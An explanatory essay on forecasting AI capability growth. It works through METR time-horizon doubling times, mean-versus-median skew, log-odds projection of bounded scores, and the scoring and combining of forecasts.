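| Warn people about the bias | Most people who knew of it still underestimated fast growth | The one successful warning included the doubling time |

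A calculator would reduce the bias most, and this is the least surprising result. The formula gives the right answer to anyone who knows the growth rate, and no experiment is needed to show that. The experiments are more informative about how people do when they have to rely on judgement, such as when they read a news report or hear a growth rate in a meeting.

### From epidemics to AI

None of these experiments asked anyone to forecast AI. Most of the participants were students or people recruited online, who had little reason to care about the answer beyond a small payment. Researchers usually measured the effect immediately, so we don't know whether people who learned to count doublings would still do it months later. Professional forecasters may already use doubling times and calculators, in which case these remedies would help them little.

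The remedies with the best evidence also depend on a known growth rate. The Swiss students were given a fixed doubling time of three days for the epidemic. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has ranged from three to seven months, depending on the period, and a forecaster can't work out by counting doublings which figure to use or how long it will last. In the experiments with graphs and raw numbers, people had to judge the growth rate from data, as forecasters do, but those experiments covered only days or weeks.

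A remedy for the bias can make a forecast worse when growth slows. In the German experiment, exponential growth implied 1.6 million American infections by 9 April 2020, but growth slowed, and the United States had confirmed fewer than 500,000 by then. A student who guessed half a million showed the bias but was much closer to the confirmed count than one who calculated the exponential growth correctly. Tests of these remedies on AI forecasts should therefore compare the forecasts with actual results and include some trends that slowed.

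## How should a forecaster project a growing AI capability?

A calculator can compound any growth rate correctly, but the forecaster still has to choose the rate, judge how long it will last and say how uncertain both are. The following procedure covers those judgments.

1. Name the quantity, the organisation that measures it and the date that will settle the forecast. Check whether the quantity has a maximum and how far existing tests can measure it.
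2. Start from the latest measurement and fit the past trend in logarithms, or in log-odds if the quantity is a percentage.
3. Calculate the result for several doubling times, taken from different stretches of the data.
4. List what must keep growing for the trend to hold.
5. Give each doubling time a probability, and add one slower and one faster than the data show.
6. Compare the result with two simple forecasts: that nothing changes, and that the long-run trend continues.
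7. Combine the forecast with other people's.
8. Write it down with the reasons, and score it when the date comes.

### A one-year forecast of the time horizon

In January 2026 METR published a table that listed a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025. Suppose a forecaster used the table to predict the longest horizon METR would report by 24 November 2026.

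The horizon has no fixed maximum, so the forecaster can fit a straight line to its logarithm. A fit to the minutes themselves would depend almost entirely on the newest models, because a 10% error on a 12-hour horizon is about 200 times as many minutes as a 10% error on GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon.

If T is the doubling time in days, a year contains 365/T doublings, and the forecast in minutes is:

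**320 × 2^(365/T)**

With T = 131 days, a year contains 2.8 doublings, which increase 320 minutes by a factor of 6.9, to 37 hours. The table shows this forecast beside several others.

| Method | Doubling time | Forecast for 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 5.3 hours |
| Straight line through GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | none | 11 hours |
| Exponential through GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 188 days | 21 hours |
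| Trend since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

The second and third rows use the same two measurements. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, so the record rose by 106 minutes in 109 days. Compounding that growth instead of extending it linearly raises the forecast from 11 to 21 hours, a factor of 1.8. Moving the start of the fitting window from 2019 to 2024 raises the forecast from 19 to 93 hours, a factor of 4.8. Over one year, choosing the wrong window can therefore cause a larger error than failing to compound.

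There is no formula for choosing how much past data to fit a trend to. A short window responds quickly to a change of pace but depends on a handful of models, while a long one includes years when developers used different methods. The growth rate is uncertain even within one window. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a projected time horizon of anywhere from 57 down to 26 hours.

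The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and at a doubling time of 131 days, its ends give forecasts of 20 and 84 hours. The choice of tasks affects both the starting value and the doubling time. On METR's previous set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which give a forecast of 49 hours. Changing the tasks nearly doubled the fastest forecast without any new model.

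### What METR reported

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, above all three trends. Even the 89-day trend had reached only about 11 hours by the end of that month. But METR (2026) showed in March that leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, slightly below the slowest trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

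On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The three trends projected horizons of about 10, 13 and 19 hours for that date. The result counted against the two slower trends, but we can't tell how far off they were because 16 hours is only a lower bound.

The choice of window affects the forecasts more than METR's correction of 3 March, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the three forecasts would drop to about 15, 30 and 74 hours, a loss of a third of a doubling, or between one and two months of progress. The later fits also hardly differ from January's. Poleg, whose chart runs to April 2026, gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

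A bigger problem was that none of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so the tests could not confirm the forecasts of 37 and 93 hours. A forecaster who asked in January how METR would measure 93 hours would have seen that the measurement depended on METR building longer tasks in time.

METR did so in November. According to Faisal, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the 131-day forecast was off by a tenth of a doubling, and the other two trends by about one doubling each. The straight line was too low by nearly two doublings, and "no change" by nearly three. The 40-hour figure is rough, second-hand and based on a different set of tasks, but the 131-day forecast would have been closest for any result between about 27 and 58 hours.

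The ranking also depends on how the forecaster worded the question. METR dates a horizon by the model's release, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that reached a working week, in early September. By then the 131-day trend had reached 24 hours and the 89-day trend 49, so the faster trend was closer. Either trend could rank first if a question about "the horizon in November 2026" doesn't say which date counts.

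### What must keep growing

A trend in the time horizon depends on growing supplies of compute, money and electricity, a steady flow of better methods, and more tasks that developers can use for training. The forecaster should note, for each of these, what would show that it was failing. Developers may already have ordered most of the chips needed for a one-year forecast to hold, but a five-year forecast requires almost everything on the list to grow far beyond present levels.

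It helps to calculate what continued growth would require. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to about $780,000 a day for each researcher. Either that growth will slow or prices will fall sharply, and a forecaster who relies on the trend should say which they expect.

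Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR looked for such obstacles during its study of Anthropic and found no evidence of major limits on algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about it several times during the study.

### Giving weight to slower and faster growth

The next table assigns illustrative probabilities to the three measured trends, plus a slowdown and an acceleration. Each forecaster has to choose their own probabilities by judgement, using the list of conditions.

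| Scenario | Doubling time | Probability | Forecast after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp slowdown | 300 days | 10% | 12 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | 196 days | 25% | 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 131 days | 35% | 37 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | 20% | 93 hours |
| Further acceleration | 60 days | 10% | 362 hours |

A forecaster in late 2026 has more reason to take acceleration seriously, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in its system card (a technical report) for the Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The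 evidence justifies a higher probability of acceleration, but not a doubled growth rate for the whole field.

### Why the mean exceeds the median

The median of the forecast in the table is 37 hours, the point at which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, with each scenario weighted by its probability, is 74 hours. The acceleration scenario contributes 36 of those 74 hours, although its probability is only 10%.

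This happens whenever a growth rate is uncertain. Suppose a forecaster expects three doublings and thinks two or four equally likely as alternatives. The quantity will grow 4-fold, 8-fold or 16-fold. One doubling too many adds 8 to the middle figure, and one too few takes away only 4, so the average of the three is 9.3. If the number of doublings follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, then:

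**mean / median = e^((s ln 2)²/2)**

The mean is 27% above the median when s is 1, and 2.6 times the median when s is 2. Longer forecasts have a larger s because an error in the growth rate compounds over time. If the three measured trends are equally likely, the mean after one year is 50 hours and the median is 37. After three years, the mean is about 10,000 hours and the median is about 1,800.

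The experiments in *Hidden Skewness* show that people find it hard to judge how random gains and losses compound. In one, an asset starts at 10,000 and, in each of 12 periods, is equally likely to gain 70% or lose 60%. Participants could win €20 by picking which of five ranges its final value would fall in. The lowest range, up to 6,400, had an 80% chance of winning, but only 6% of participants chose it. The largest group, 43%, chose 12,800 to 19,200.

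That range contains the mean, which is about 18,000. The median is 989, since six gains and six losses multiply the starting value by 0.68^6. A few paths with many gains pull the mean far above the typical result. Another 45% of participants chose one of the two neighbouring ranges. The asset can't finish in either, because it ends at about 4,200 with seven gains, 17,900 with eight and 76,000 with nine.

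Experience helped only a little. In a related experiment, 68 students in Berlin made similar choices five times and saw a sample result after each round. None placed the median correctly in the first round, and 86% still put it too high in the fifth. Their error was much smaller in a version that worked out the possible results after two periods and pointed out that they were lopsided.

Participants in another of the experiments made the opposite mistake. An asset gained either 80% or 10% in every period, and 89% of them gave too low a value for its most likely result. An AI forecaster can make both mistakes, underestimating fast growth by failing to compound it and overestimating the typical result of volatile growth by ignoring the lopsided spread of outcomes.

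A forecaster should therefore say whether a figure is a mean or a median. The median suits a question about the typical outcome, and the mean suits a budget when cost rises in proportion to the quantity. The range should also extend further above the median than below it. In the example, the 80% range of 19 to 93 hours extends 18 hours below the median and 56 above it.

### Scores with a maximum

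If a capability is measured as a success rate p, the forecaster can project its log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through them never leads to a score above 100%.

There is also a reason to expect the line to be straight. In METR's model, a system with time horizon h attempts a task that takes a person time t, and its log-odds of success are:

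**β(ln h − ln t)**

Here β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon h grows exponentially and β stays the same, ln h and the log-odds of success on any fixed set of tasks each rise by a constant amount every month. The same progress therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon and an S-curve in the score.

OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. Their odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85 in seven months. If the odds grow by the same factor over the next seven months, they will reach 2.43, which is a success rate of 71% (2.43/3.43). The table extends this calculation and repeats it for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

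| Date | 2–4 hours, straight line | 2–4 hours, log-odds | 4–8 hours, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (measured) | 23% | 23% | 13% |
| October 2026 (measured) | 46% | 46% | 35% |
| May 2027 | 69% | 71% | 66% |
| December 2027 | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| July 2028 | 115% | 95% | 96% |

The straight-line projection works for one more step and then passes 100%. The log-odds projections stay between 0 and 100%, but they implausibly show agents doing better at the longer tasks than at the shorter ones by 2028. Two measurements are too few to estimate a slope accurately, and small differences between slopes add up over time. Using one shared slope for both kinds of task would keep the projections from crossing.

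The true maximum may also be below 100%, since some tasks are ambiguous or impossible. If agents could never complete more than 90% of the tasks, the forecaster would use p/(0.9 − p) instead, and the projection for December 2027 would fall from 87% to 82%.

Neither method works when the score is zero, because the log-odds are undefined. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but misses abilities it doesn't have yet. For those, he reasons from the human brain. Developers can already match the brain's estimated computing power and lifetime training, so they still need a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found. He assumes that finding one will take between the computing done so far and 10^45 operations, with every factor of ten equally likely. If total computing grows 1,000-fold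 by 2030, the chance of success is about 20%, which he halves to about 10% to allow for doubts about the model.

Erdil is right that a row of zeros contains no trend. But his 10% estimate is much weaker than a forecast from data, because it follows almost entirely from the assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely. A forecaster can use such an estimate to avoid treating a new ability as impossible, but should keep it separate from a measured trend.

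### Capability, use and economic effect

A forecast of what AI can do in a test is a weak guide by itself to how much people will use it or how it will affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and changes in society, and the gaps between them can be large. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

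Results on real work already differ from benchmark results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can do a day of an employee's work.

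Use of AI can also grow faster than its ability, because researchers can run many agents at once even if the success rate doesn't rise. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents' working time at OpenAI rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day.

An economic forecast needs even more quantities. Erdil reconstructs a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Language models could affect about 20% of work, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Labour makes up half the cost of those tasks, and AI cuts that labour cost by 30%, so the tasks become 15% cheaper. Together these figures give a gain of about 0.8%.

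Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better versions of existing models. But he objects that the 20% is the share of work AI could affect at the time, while a ten-year forecast should allow for new abilities. The calculation is still a useful template because a forecaster who expects AI to affect 60% of work can change that one number and keep the assumptions about cost and adoption explicit.

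### Combining and scoring forecasts

Combining several people's forecasts is usually safer than relying on one. The academics who guessed about savings gave widely different answers, but their median was nearly correct. For a compounding quantity, it is better to take the median forecast, or to average the number of doublings each one implies, than to average the final values. For forecasts of 19, 37 and 93 hours, the median is 37, averaging the doublings gives about 40, and averaging the final values gives about 50.

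Averaging forecasts helps less if everyone relies on the same chart. Suppose each of nine forecasters has a typical error of one doubling. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is a third of a doubling. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about three-quarters of a doubling. A group gains more from someone who works from chip orders or experience of real tasks than from another person who extends METR's trend line.

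Kucharski recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens, since people easily forget how badly they misjudged exponential growth. The record should include the date, the source of the starting value, the range, the reasons and the events that would prompt a new forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such events for people who expect slow progress: AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

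A simple way to score a single-figure forecast is by its error in doublings, which treats half and double the true value as equally wrong. For an 80% range, one standard rule adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Measured in doublings, a range of 19 to 93 hours is 2.3 wide and a range of 33 to 42 hours is 0.3 wide. If the result is 40 hours, both ranges contain it, so each scores its width and the narrow one does better. If the result is 60 hours, the narrow range scores 5.5 and the wide one still scores 2.3.

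A forecaster should also score the two simple forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than trend extrapolation, so a forecaster who departs from the trend needs evidence that the departures help. One good result isn't enough, especially if the forecaster could have chosen the fitting window after seeing the outcome.

### Common failures

- Some forecasts start from an old measurement. If the horizon doubles every four months, a figure that is nine months old is already too low by a factor of nearly five.
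- Others use a single doubling time. A forecaster who trusted only the trend since 2024 would have predicted 93 hours, and the precise arithmetic would have hidden how much depended on that choice.
- Some go past a ceiling. The ceiling can belong to the quantity, such as a 100% success rate, or to the test, such as METR's longest task of 30 hours.
- A forecaster can also correct for exponential-growth bias when there is none. Someone who calculates 37 hours, remembers that people underestimate exponential growth and raises the answer to 60 has corrected a mistake the formula doesn't make. The experiments measured the bias in people's guesses. A calculated forecast may still be too low, but then the growth rate or the starting value is wrong, and the forecaster should change that instead.
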